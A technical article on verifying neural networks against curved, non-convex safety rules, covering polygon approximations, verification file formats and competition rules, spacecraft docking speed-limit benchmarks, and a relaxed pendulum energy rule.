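# Neural-network verification when the unsafe region is curved and non-convex

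## What verifiers accept, and why curved regions fall outside

Neural-network verification is part of formal methods, the field of computer science that tries to prove statements about programs instead of testing them. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of permitted inputs and a safety rule. It tries either to prove that the network obeys the rule on every input in the set or to find an input on which it does not. The set is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover every input. Engineers want stronger assurance than passed tests for networks that steer vehicles or help run a power grid.

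Most verifiers require the user to describe both the permitted inputs and the forbidden outputs with linear constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of variables, such as 2y₁ − y₂ ≥ 3. Many real safety rules are nonlinear. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, a speed limit for motion in a plane bounds the velocity by a circle, and the energy of a swinging pendulum contains a cosine. Researchers have approximated the resulting curved regions, relaxed them, cut them into pieces, or rebuilt them inside the network. The drawbacks of each approach depend on how verifiers work and on which side of the boundary is forbidden.

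### A query on a two-input network

Take a network that turns two position errors of a small vehicle, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, into two components of velocity, y₁ and y₂, in metres per second. It has one hidden layer of two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  and  h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + h₂  and  y₂ = h₁ − h₂

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the larger of zero and its input, and a ReLU network is built from such units. Each unit is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input). The lines x₁ + x₂ = 0 and x₁ − x₂ = 0 cut the square of inputs into four triangles, and the network is linear on each triangle. Larger networks are also linear on each piece, but they have a great many pieces. Each piece is a polytope, a bounded region where finitely many linear constraints all hold.

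Suppose the rule is that y₁ must never exceed 2.5. The outputs that break the rule form the unsafe region, and the verifier's query is whether some input in the square has an output in that region. This is the reverse of how people usually state safety rules. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that specifications in the contest, which has run every year since 2020, define a counterexample. If no input satisfies the specification, the answer is "unsat" and the network is safe. If one does, the answer is "sat" and the tool has to produce that input. The tool can also answer "unknown".

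A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if it always reaches an answer and reports only real violations. Many useful tools are sound but not complete. One example is SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 contest. It searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then computes bounds on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if neither step settles the query.

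The verification described so far is open-loop, meaning it concerns a single pass from inputs to outputs. In closed-loop verification, the network steers a system, each output changes the next input, and the property concerns what happens over time. Kaulen and colleagues give the example of a car that has to keep a safe distance over some time horizon. The two kinds of verification are connected by invariants, which are sets of states that the controlled system never leaves once it is inside. To prove that a set is invariant, it is enough to show that from every state in it, the network's action leads to a next state that is also in it. An open-loop verifier can check this one-step condition if the system's motion and the set's boundary, which is very often curved, can be expressed in terms the verifier accepts.

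### How the main kinds of verifier work

The first family pushes the whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. With plain intervals, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. Adding them gives y₁ ≤ 4, although the true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the interval method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, when in fact h₁ reaches 2 only at the corner where x₂ = 1, and h₂ is zero there. A zonotope, which is the image of a box under a linear map, keeps part of this dependence and lowers the bound to 3 on this network. Star sets, which the tools NNV and nnenum use, can be exact because the method splits the set whenever a ReLU can be either on or off and carries each part forward as a separate polytope.

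The tool uses linear constraints both to describe its flat-sided shapes and to check whether the final shape touches the unsafe region. If that region is a half-space, the solution set of one linear constraint, the check is easy because it only requires maximising a weighted sum w·y over the shape. For a zonotope with centre c and generators g₁, …, gₖ, the maximum is w·c + |w·g₁| + … + |w·gₖ|. For a star set, finding the maximum means solving a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Solvers do this quickly even with thousands of variables.

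Linear bound propagation works with formulas instead of shapes. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never lies above it and one that never lies below. For an input z between −2 and 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both units gives

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

This method is a relaxation, which replaces a hard constraint with a weaker one that is easier to solve. A proof for the weaker constraint also holds for the original. A bound of 3 would rule out y₁ > 3.5 but leave y₁ > 2.5 open. The usual remedy is branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each until it has proved every part safe or found a violation. If the first unit is off, y₁ = h₂ ≤ 2. If the first is on and the second is off, y₁ = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. If both are on, y₁ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. The network is safe because these three cases cover every input.

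The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won both the 2025 and the 2026 contest, combines bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. It also accepts curved functions inside the network, such as sine and sigmoid, by fitting straight lines above and below them. But at the end it bounds a weighted sum of outputs.

A third family treats the network and the rule as one system of constraints and searches for a solution. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver decides whether some assignment of numbers satisfies a logical formula. Verifiers in this style, such as NeuralSAT and Marabou, guess which ReLUs are on, check whether the remaining linear constraints have a common solution, and backtrack if they do not. Mixed-integer programming does the same by giving each unit a switch variable d that must be 0 or 1. For a unit whose input z lies between −2 and 2, the constraints h ≥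 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d and h ≤ z + 2(1 − d) force h to equal max(0, z). Both searches again rely on solving linear programs. By Farkas's lemma, if linear constraints contradict one another, some weighted sum of them gives a single inequality that is plainly false, which a separate program can check. Marabou can write out its proofs in this form.

### Curvature and non-convexity are separate troubles

A region is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring and the region outside a disc are not. A linear constraint defines a half-space, which is convex. Any intersection of half-spaces is also convex, so a single set of linear constraints that must all hold cannot describe a non-convex region.

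A list of sets of linear constraints can describe a non-convex region. For example, the outside of a square is non-convex, but a point lies outside exactly when it is beyond the left side, beyond the right side, above the top, or below the bottom. Each alternative is a half-plane. A query written as a list of alternatives, each a set of constraints that must all hold, is in disjunctive normal form (normal form, for short). Verifiers process the alternatives one at a time. The contests use this form, and Kaulen and colleagues describe the specifications as disjunctions over conjunctions on both the input and output sides. Their example is an image classifier that must keep its label under small changes to the image, where the unsafe region is "class 1 scores higher, or class 2 does, or class 3", and so on.

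A non-convex region with flat sides therefore needs a longer description, sometimes a much longer one. Suppose the permitted inputs are positions outside ten rectangular obstacles. Each position must lie beyond at least one of the four sides of every obstacle, and multiplying out these choices gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, alternatives. Many of them are empty or overlap, but identifying those takes further work.

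By contrast, no finite list of linear constraints can describe a curved region exactly. Any region built from finitely many linear constraints, combined in any order with "and" and "or", has its boundary on finitely many straight lines (planes, in higher dimensions). A line meets a circle in at most two points, so finitely many lines cover only finitely many points of the circle. Even a disc, which is convex, therefore has no exact description of this kind.

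Curvature and non-convexity also differ in how hard they make the underlying mathematics. Suppose the vehicle must keep its velocity out of a forbidden disc. On one linear piece of the network, the verifier would need to find the point of a polytope nearest to the disc's centre. This is a convex optimisation problem that good algorithms solve quickly even in high dimensions; the obstacle is mostly that the tools and their input formats do not support it. If the velocity must instead stay inside a disc, as a speed limit requires, the unsafe region is the outside, which is both curved and non-convex. The verifier then needs the polytope's farthest point from the centre. That point always lies at a corner, but a polytope in many dimensions can have exponentially many corners, and finding the farthest one is NP-hard in general.

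### Which way an approximation has to err

The common workaround is to replace the curved region with a flat-sided one. Whether a proof still holds for the original problem depends on whether the replacement is too large or too small. Let I be the true set of permitted inputs and U the true unsafe region. If a user enlarges them to I′ and U′, and the verifier proves that no input in I′ leads to an output in U′, then no input in I leads to an output in U. Both replacements must therefore be over-approximations, which contain the true sets, rather than under-approximations, which fit inside them. People often describe the safe region instead, and its replacement must fit inside the true one, because enlarging the unsafe region shrinks the safe one. For a rule of the form "if the state satisfies P, the action satisfies Q", the user has to loosen P and tighten Q. If the rule ties inputs and outputs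 together, the user has to enlarge the set of forbidden pairs.

Suppose the small network's speed limit is 3 metres per second, so the rule is y₁² + y₂² ≤ 9. The network's possible outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 2) and (2, −2). The greatest speed is √8, about 2.83 metres per second, so the network obeys the limit.

If we replace the disc with the square whose corners lie on the axes at distance 3, the safe region becomes |y₁| + |y₂| ≤ 3. The square lies inside the disc, as it should, but (2, 2) falls outside the square, so the verifier reports a violation. This is a spurious counterexample, which exists only because of an approximation to the region or the network. An octagon with its corners on the same circle, four of them on the axes, avoids this problem. Its sides come no closer to the centre than 2.77, the whole triangle fits inside, and the proof succeeds with an unsafe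 region of eight alternatives. Adding sides leaves out less of the disc but increases the number of alternatives. For a circle, simple formulas give the error for a given number of sides.

Using a square drawn around the disc, with |y₁| ≤ 3 and |y₂| ≤ 3, has the opposite problem. It causes no spurious alarms, but passing the check doesn't prove that the network is safe. A network that commanded (2.9, 2.9) would pass, even though its speed would be 4.1, which is outside the disc.

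The same pattern holds for inputs. Suppose the permitted inputs form the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 and the user has enlarged it to the square from the earlier examples. Any proof for the square covers the disc, but a violation in the square may lie outside the disc. If the speed limit drops to 2.5, the network is safe over the disc, where it never exceeds 2. At the corner (1, 1) of the square it produces 2.83, so the verifier returns an input that the vehicle can never encounter.

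Under-approximations are useful for finding violations. If an input lies in a region inside I and its output lies in a region inside U, the violation is real. However, under-approximations cannot certify that no violations exist. SobolBox, another entrant in the contests, samples the network at many points and uses the range of observed outputs to estimate the true range. This estimate is an under-approximation. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reproduce the developer's statement that the tool's "unsat" answers carry high confidence but are unsound.

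Checking a suspected counterexample takes little computation, however curved the rule is, because it only requires running the input through the network and evaluating the original formula. A method can therefore send a linear approximation of the rule to an ordinary verifier, then test any counterexample it returns against the exact rule. The Mosaic algorithm does roughly this with a braking rule in cruise control.

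### What the standard formats allow

The claim that verifiers accept only linear rules needs qualification, because the file format, the tools and the contest allow different kinds of rules, and what is allowed has changed recently.

Verifiers read queries in a common language, VNN-LIB, alongside a network file in ONNX format. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with the language's first version. That version had no formal grammar, so tools read incompatible dialects. It allowed only one network, with one input and one output. It also had no types to distinguish real numbers from the rounded numbers that computers use, and it didn't define the mathematical problem that a file represents.

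The second version, which Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced in December 2025, has a grammar in which an arithmetic expression may be a constant, a variable, or a sum, difference or product of other expressions. Nothing in it stops a user from multiplying two variables. The speed limit from the example fits on one line:

`(assert (> (+ (* Y[0,0] Y[0,0]) (* Y[0,1] Y[0,1])) 9.0))`

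Users can express any polynomial rule this way, with "and" and "or" in any arrangement and with inputs and outputs in the same inequality. The grammar does not include division, square roots, sines or exponentials. Users can often remove a fraction from a rule by multiplying through by the denominator, if its sign is known, but they cannot remove a cosine.

The sources disagree about how much of this is new. Roy and colleagues write that the second version offers the same arithmetic operations as the first. Ladner and colleagues write that the first version could not express linear arithmetic constraints, and credit the second with non-linear operations. There was no formal grammar, so what a file could contain depended in effect on each tool's parser. The contest's benchmarks support Ladner and colleagues' account. One of them, LinearizeNN, asks whether a controller's output stays within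 a band around a linear function of its input. Its proposers had to add a connection that copies the inputs to the network's output, plus an extra linear layer, because the format did not allow constraints that relate inputs to outputs directly. The proposers of a power-grid benchmark also built the sines, cosines and squares of their constraints into the network as extra layers.

The standard allows polynomial constraints, but a given tool may not be able to solve them. The standard therefore defines fragments of the language, so that developers can state which ones their tool supports, and a common command for the tool to report this. According to Roy and colleagues, this lets developers adopt the new format without adding non-linear arithmetic. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports, and users can search it for tools that declare support for polynomial arithmetic.

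Marabou 2.0's developers described it in 2024, before the new format existed. Its programming interface accepts linear constraints and twelve other types, but Marabou treats them in three quite different ways, so "supports" can mean different things.

| Type of constraint | Treatment in Marabou 2.0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping, lists of alternatives | Exact, by splitting into linear cases |
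| Sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent | Convex relaxation, with a refinement loop that tightens it where it proves too loose |
| Softmax, product of two variables | Bounds and convex relaxation only |

The last row is the relevant one for curved rules. A user can build y₁² + y₂² from products, and Marabou will enclose each product between simpler bounds, which is sometimes enough for a proof. When it is not, neither the exact case-splitting search nor the refinement loop applies to products, so Marabou has no complete procedure for a polynomial rule.

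The contest has begun to test such rules. In 2025 the specifications were disjunctions of conjunctions, written in the old format. The general rules for 2026 kept that description, but every benchmark in the regular track came in both the old and new formats, and the extended track included four benchmarks that exist only in the new one. One of these four, adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026, has a single network and 50 of the contest's 3,618 queries, each with a time budget of about 100 seconds. Five of the thirteen tools entered every benchmark, including α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. PyRAT's team reports that it extended the tool to handle the new format's more complex properties. CORA's developers entered two of the other new-format benchmarks but not this one. Entering a benchmark is weak evidence that a tool can solve it, because a correct answer earns ten points, a wrong one loses 150,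 and "unknown" carries no penalty.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A curved boundary is defined over the real numbers, but a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result. Roy and colleagues note that many verifiers still treat the network as a function on the real numbers, so their proofs are not strictly sound for the program that will run. The new format lets users declare a query's variables as 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, or as `real`. By choosing `real`, the user explicitly permits the tool to ignore rounding and acknowledges that the result may therefore be unsound.

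The choice of number type affects a polynomial rule as well as the network, because the standard defines multiplication and comparison according to the declared type. In a 32-bit query, the squares and the sum in the speed limit are rounded, so the edge of the region they define differs slightly from the true circle.

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a tolerance enlarges the region in which a violation may lie. One tool could then prove the original property while another produced a "valid" counterexample to it. Since 2026, a submitted input has to satisfy the input constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If that output meets the constraints only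 to within 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result cannot count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since an output very near the boundary can still fall on either side depending on the details of the computation.

### How much harder the exact problem is

Even with linear rules, verification is hard in the worst case. For ReLU networks, deciding whether some input produces an output that satisfies a set of linear constraints is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given a list of which units are on, a linear program can quickly confirm that a violation exists. It is NP-hard because any Boolean satisfiability problem can be written as a network with linear constraints. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. Two ReLUs compute |x − ½|, and requiring this to be at least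 ½ forces x to be 0 or 1. A clause such as "a or not b or c" becomes the constraint a + (1 − b) + c ≥ 1. A verifier that always answered such queries quickly could therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which hardly anyone believes is possible. Practical tools do well on many large networks because the networks people build are not worst cases.

With polynomial rules the problem stays decidable, meaning that some algorithm always terminates with the right answer. A ReLU can be expressed in polynomials, since h = max(0, z) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. The network and the rule can then be combined into one statement that there exist real numbers satisfying certain polynomial inequalities, and Alfred Tarski showed in the middle of the twentieth century that a mechanical procedure can decide every such statement. The best-known practical method, cylindrical algebraic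 decomposition, can take time that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, and the encoding has at least one variable for every hidden unit. Other methods have better theoretical bounds, but a network with thousands of units is still far too large for an exact polynomial solver that doesn't use the network's layer structure. If rules may also contain sines over an unbounded range, no algorithm can decide every case.

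## Replacing circles with polygons in a spacecraft's speed limit

Exact solvers for polynomial rules cannot handle networks of a useful size, so people who want a proof usually approximate the rule. Circles are the easiest curves to approximate, because a regular polygon follows a circle closely and simple trigonometry gives the error. Several research groups have studied one rule built from circles, a speed limit for a docking spacecraft.

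### The benchmark and its rule

In the benchmark, a spacecraft (the deputy) fires small thrusters to reach another one (the chief), which sits at the origin of the coordinates. A network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards, reads the deputy's position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, v_y) and sets the thrust. Ravaioli and colleagues published the task in 2022. Their set, as *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) recounts, covered docking in a plane, docking in three dimensions, and an underactuated satellite, one that cannot push itself directly in every direction. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, give the planar speed limit as

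√(vₓ² + v_y²) ≤ 0.2 + 2ω·√(x² + y²)

in metres and seconds. Here ω = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief moves round its orbit, about 102 minutes per lap. The limit is 0.2 m/s at the chief, 0.22 at a distance of 10 metres and 0.41 at 100 metres.

According to *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), the constants reflect a spacecraft's natural elliptical paths. The factor 2ω comes from the equations of motion, which allow a deputy drifting without thrust to circle the chief on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. At the two points nearest the chief, the deputy's speed is exactly 2ω times its distance. The ratio is lower elsewhere, so the rule permits all such drifting with 0.2 m/s to spare. Versions of the rule differ slightly. The 2024 paper subtracts a docking radius of 10 metres from the distance, while *Ablation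 Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) uses the same constants for docking in two and three dimensions.

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems, includes the planar task in its neural-network control category. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) restates the competition's rule with the same formula, which must hold at all times, including between the controller's decisions. The controller decides once a second, and the competition's specification covers 40 of these steps.

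In the planar task, the deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms, and each component of its thrust lies between −1 and 1 newton. Over a step of fixed length, its next position and velocity are weighted sums of the current ones and the thrust, because the sines and cosines in the solution depend only on the length of the step. A ReLU controller followed by one second of motion is therefore piecewise linear, which suits linear tools well. The curvature comes from the speed limit, which contains two Euclidean lengths, and from the round docking area.

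Neither the safe set nor the unsafe set is convex. Two deputies at (100, 0) and (−100, 0), both moving at 0.4 m/s in the x direction, are within the limit of 0.405 m/s at those positions. Their midpoint is the chief's position at the origin, where the same velocity is twice the limit. Two deputies at the origin moving at 0.3 m/s in opposite directions are both too fast, but the midpoint of their velocities is zero, which is safe.

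### A constant limit and a round keep-out zone

Suppose for a moment that the limit is 0.2 m/s everywhere. The unsafe velocities lie outside a disc, so a sound polygon has to fit inside it. Place the n corners of a regular polygon on the circle. The centre, a corner and the midpoint of an adjoining side form a right-angled triangle with an angle of π/n at the centre, so every side lies at a distance of 0.2·cos(π/n). If θᵢ = 2πi/n is the direction in which the i-th side faces, a velocity counts as unsafe when

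vₓ·cos θᵢ + v_y·sin θᵢ > 0.2·cos(π/n)  for at least one i from 1 to n.

In disjunctive normal form, the unsafe region outside an n-sided polygon is n alternatives with one linear constraint each. The polygon excludes some speeds within the original limit. The loss is greatest toward the middle of each side, where it is a fraction 1 − cos(π/n) of the limit, or about 4.9/n². Doubling the number of sides therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter.

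Unlike a speed limit, a round keep-out zone makes the inside of the circle unsafe, so the polygon has to surround the circle. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a docking task in which the chief occupies a forbidden sphere with a radius of 5 metres, which is a disc in the plane. Each side of the polygon touches the circle, and a position counts as unsafe when x·cos θᵢ + y·sin θᵢ ≤ 5 for all n sides. Because these constraints must all hold at once, the verifier solves one slightly larger linear program on each linear piece of the network instead of n separate ones. The error is at the corners, which extend beyond the circle by a fraction 1/cos(π/n) − 1 of the radius.

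| Sides | Speed lost at worst | Lowest speed refused, limit 0.2 m/s | Overhang at corners | Overhang, radius 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.6% | 0.185 m/s | 8.2% | 41 cm |
| 16 | 1.9% | 0.196 m/s | 2.0% | 10 cm |
| 32 | 0.5% | 0.199 m/s | 0.5% | 2.4 cm |
| 400 | 0.003% | 0.19999 m/s | 0.003% | 0.15 mm |

A planner can use a single flat boundary instead of a polygon. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, the optimal-control program that supplies example trajectories keeps the deputy beyond one such boundary at each time step, placed at right angles to the line from the chief. This rules out more than half of the space, most of it safe, but the planner only has to find one safe path. A verifier needs every side of the polygon because it has to account for every position the deputy could reach.

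### When the limit grows with distance

With the full rule, both sides of the inequality contain a length. For a vector u, let M(u) be the largest of its projections onto n evenly spaced directions. No projection is longer than the vector itself, and at least one of the directions lies within an angle of π/n of it. Hence

M(u) ≤ |u| ≤ M(u)/cos(π/n).

To enlarge the unsafe region, the user has to overestimate the speed and underestimate the distance. A state with velocity v and position p therefore counts as unsafe when

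M(v)/cos(π/n) > 0.2 + 2ω·M(p).

The condition holds if at least one projection of the velocity exceeds the right side for every projection of the position. With n directions, this gives n alternatives of n inequalities each. The errors from approximating velocity and position add up. At 100 metres, with 8 directions, the approximate rule can reject a speed of 0.361 m/s, about 11% below the true limit of 0.405 m/s. With 32 directions, the gap is at most 0.7%.

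Mandal and colleagues used 400 directions, according to their companion paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024). In normal form, this would produce 160,000 inequalities, which they avoid writing out. Replacing each component of a vector with its absolute value doesn't change the vector's length, so they need only consider the 101 directions in one quarter of the circle. Marabou handles the remaining maxima and absolute values exactly. The formulas come from work on the design of multibeam satellites.

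Although 32 directions already bring the error below one per cent, 400 can be useful because one of the checks that Mandal and colleagues set out is more sensitive to the error than the table suggests. This check searches for a state that obeys the limit but is followed one step later by a state that breaks it. To be sound, it has to enlarge both conditions, so it admits some starting states that are slightly too fast and counts some next states slightly below the limit as violations. For example, a deputy 10 metres out that heads straight for the chief at the limit has to lose about 0.00045 m/s in the next second under the exact rule, because the limit falls as it approaches. With 8 directions, it passes the enlarged check only if it loses about 0.019 m/s, roughly forty times as much, so a controller that brakes gently produces a spurious counterexample. With 400 directions, the extra braking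 is below 0.00001 m/s.

Another way around this difficulty is to replace the true unsafe region with the polygonal one everywhere. The verifier then proves that a deputy starting inside the polygonal safe region stays inside it, and so also obeys the true limit. This excludes only the starting states between the polygonal and curved boundaries. The certificate proofs described below use this approach.

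The docking area is a target rather than a hazard, so the polygon that replaces it must fit inside it. If the polygon extended beyond the area, the verifier could count a deputy as docked when it was still outside. The benchmark's docking area is a disc with a radius of 0.5 metres. Mandal and colleagues use a square with sides of 0.7 metres, whose corners lie 0.495 metres from the centre, just inside the disc.

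### More dimensions, many more faces

Polygons work well here because the vectors have only two components. For a ball in d dimensions, the number of flat faces needed for a relative error of ε grows in proportion to ε^(−(d−1)/2). This is because a flat face stays within ε of a unit sphere only over a cap of radius about √(2ε). The sphere's surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the cap's area is proportional to ε^((d−1)/2), and the number of caps needed to cover the sphere grows as the inverse of that area.

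A polygon needs 23 sides to approximate a circle with an error of 1%. For a ball in higher dimensions, dividing the area of the sphere by the area of one cap gives a lower bound on the number of faces: 200 in three dimensions, about 1,700 in four, and more than 100,000 in six. The gap widens as the error shrinks, because cutting the error by a factor of 100 takes ten times as many sides for a circle, but 100 times as many faces in three dimensions and 100,000 times as many in six.

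The dimension of each shape to be approximated depends on the number of components inside its square root, not on the number of variables in the whole query. The planar docking state has four variables, but its rule contains two lengths of two components each, so circles suffice. Docking in three dimensions has six variables and needs two ordinary spheres.

The user can also avoid listing the faces. The length of (a, b, c) equals the length of the two-component vector formed by c and the length of (a, b), so applying a planar approximation twice, first to (a, b) and then to the result and c, bounds a length in three dimensions. With 400 directions at each stage, the error is about 0.006%, and the formula contains roughly 200 projections. A direct list of faces with the same accuracy would have more than 30,000 entries. If the limit is constant, the user can also keep the description short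 by bounding each squared component with straight segments, as with the parabola of a braking distance. The query is shorter, but a verifier that splits cases may still have to work through many combinations of which projection is largest.

### Proofs for small ReLU controllers near the chief

Mandal and colleagues proved that the deputy docks and never breaks the speed limit on the way. Their method trains a second network, called a certificate, alongside the controller. The certificate's output must fall at every step until the deputy docks, and must stay below the values reserved for unsafe states. Marabou checks these conditions. When it finds a counterexample, the method adds nearby states to the training data and retrains both networks.

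Mandal and colleagues first had to simplify the controller. The original had two hidden layers of 256 tanh units and took the spacecraft's speed and the current speed limit as extra inputs. They removed those two inputs, which depend nonlinearly on the state, and switched to two layers of 20 ReLU units. The certificate has two layers of 30 units. Simulations had been little help in choosing the controller's size. Over 4,000 trajectories, controllers with two layers of 32 units kept to the limit in 5% of runs, compared with 100% for two layers of 64 and 92% for two layers of 200.

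The speed rule enters the certificate through what the paper calls a filter, a simple test outside the network that identifies unsafe states and assigns them a fixed high value. Without it, the small certificate network would have to learn to output high values throughout the unsafe region, whose boundary in four dimensions is curved or, after the approximation, has a great many faces. With the filter in place, Marabou only has to check that no transition from a state covered by the certificate leads into the unsafe region. The filter treats the docking area in the same way.

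Each attempt had 12 hours for training and checking together. Without the filter, one of five attempts succeeded for deputies that start at rest within 1 metre of the chief along each axis, and none succeeded for larger starting squares. With the filter, all five succeeded up to 2 metres, two succeeded at 3 metres, and none succeeded beyond that. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the speed rule, because the filter also takes over the docking area.

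To cover more distant starting positions, Mandal and colleagues chained several controllers, each with its own certificate. The outermost controller brings the deputy into the region covered by the next, and so on down to the chief. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away along each axis, and the fastest run took about 5.7 hours. The benchmark usually starts the deputy 100 to 150 metres away. At the short range of these proofs, the speed limit changes little with distance, from 0.2 m/s at the chief to 0.235 m/s in the farthest corner of the permitted square. The proofs cover the deputy's state only at the time steps, not in between.

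The companion paper describes some attempts to avoid the polygon. In polar coordinates the distance to the chief is a variable, so it needs no approximation. Mandal and colleagues trained a controller in these coordinates, but the change turned the linear equations of motion into highly nonlinear ones. They approximated the new equations with OVERT, a tool that encloses nonlinear functions between piecewise linear bounds, but the result was too complex to verify. They went back to Cartesian coordinates and measured progress by the Manhattan distance |x| + |y|.

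The Manhattan distance approximates a circle with a four-sided polygon and can overstate the true distance by up to 41%. It was used here only to measure progress, where this error does not affect soundness. The property to be verified was that either the Manhattan distance to the chief or the Manhattan speed decreases within some number of steps. Marabou proved it for positions within 25 metres along each axis and velocity components up to 0.2 m/s, after a split into 71 regions that took 194 seconds each on average and 72 minutes at most. For the original network with 256 units per layer, Marabou found counterexamples in many regions for every number of steps tried. As the paper acknowledges, the property does not prove docking, because a deputy that has begun to approach might not keep getting closer.

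### Proofs from 70 metres and beyond

The tools in ARCH-COMP instead compute a set that contains every state the deputy can reach at each step, and compare it with the unsafe region. Many store these sets as boxes, with a separate interval for each variable, which makes the exact curved rule easy to check. The greatest speed occurs at the corner where both velocity components are largest in absolute value, and the smallest distance occurs at the point of the position rectangle nearest to the chief. Calculating these two values takes one square root each, so the check doesn't need polygons.

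The benchmark was still very hard for the tools. Kresse and colleagues note that no entrant in the 2025 competition could certify the whole starting region. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six tools, including their own, CLIPPER, on a version of the competition's problems with discrete time steps. CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12, but none of the six tools solved docking. Four gave no conclusive result, and two could not take the problem because they require ReLU controllers and the competition's controller uses tanh. A box makes the rule easy to check, so the more likely obstacle is the growth of the sets over 40 steps. A box discards the relation between the deputy's position and its velocity, and this loss accumulates with each step.

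Kresse and colleagues succeeded by using a different controller, a logic circuit made of small lookup tables. The circuit rounds its inputs, which divides the state space into box-shaped cells, and applies one fixed thrust throughout each cell. The verifier can therefore propagate boxes of states through the linear equations of motion without approximating a network. It also encloses the states between time steps. When a box touches the unsafe region, the method searches for a different thrust in that cell or an earlier one, changes the circuit to apply it, and continues.

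They certified three such controllers for starting positions between 70 and 120 metres along each axis and velocity components up to 0.28 m/s in either direction. This region contains the one used in the competition. The guarantee lasts until the deputy docks, and computing that far took more than 850 steps. Repair and verification together took 0.25, 0.38 and 1.09 hours for the three controllers. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in 5 cells. Before repair, the third broke the rule in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region. The repair changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The competition's tanh controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs from the same region but remains unverified.

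A polygonal rule would need a fair number of sides for this region. At (70, 70), the corner nearest to the chief, the fastest permitted start has a speed of 0.396 m/s, just under the limit of 0.403 m/s. Under the approximation of Mandal and colleagues, that starting state would count as unsafe with 8 directions, and narrowly so with 16, before the controller had acted. With 32 directions, it would count as safe.

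The two groups' running times are not directly comparable. Mandal and colleagues include the time to train the controller and the certificate, while Kresse and colleagues include only repair and verification, which they ran on a machine with a graphics processor. The certificate method also works for ordinary ReLU networks, whereas the cell-by-cell repair requires a controller that is constant on each cell.

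## Relaxing a pendulum's energy rule

A user who approximates the curve with a polygon fixes its sides before the verifier starts, and those sides stay the same however small the set of inputs is. The user can instead give the solver the curved formula itself. The solver then encloses each nonlinear term between simple bounds, which tighten as the ranges of the variables shrink. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) gave an early general account of this approach. Its main curved example is a network that predicts a pendulum's motion, and the predictions must not show the pendulum gaining energy.

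### Convex-relaxable rules

Qin and colleagues write a safety rule as F(x, y) ≤ 0, which must hold for every permitted input x and the network's output y = f(x). Most earlier work assumed that F was a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant. Qin and colleagues allow any F that is what they call convex-relaxable, meaning that an efficient procedure can take bounds on x and y and return a bounded convex set containing every triple (x, y, z) with z = F(x, y) and x and y within those bounds.

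The verifier then looks for the largest z in this set, with x and y also linked by a relaxed version of the network in which straight lines enclose each ReLU. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can find its true maximum. The search covers every real run of the network, so if the maximum is zero or less, no permitted input breaks the rule.

The definition does not require the convex set to be tight. An enormous box around the triples would satisfy it but prove nothing, so how useful the set is depends on how closely it follows F.

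### The energy rule

The network in the example is a learned simulator. It reads the pendulum's state and predicts the state a tenth of a second later. A pendulum with friction can only lose energy, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, with height h and angular velocity ω, the energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω².

The height depends on the cosine of the angle, which would normally put the rule beyond polynomial methods. Qin and colleagues avoid this by using the pendulum's coordinates as the state instead of its angle. The network's inputs are cos θ, sin θ and ω/10, so the height is a linear function of one input. But a box around a real state also contains points off the pendulum's circle. A proof has to cover these impossible states too, and a single one can make it fail.

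The simulated pendulum is 0.5 metres long. Dividing by the mass and writing h′ and ω′ for the predicted values gives

F = 9.81(h′ − h) + 0.125(ω′² − ω²) ≤ 0.

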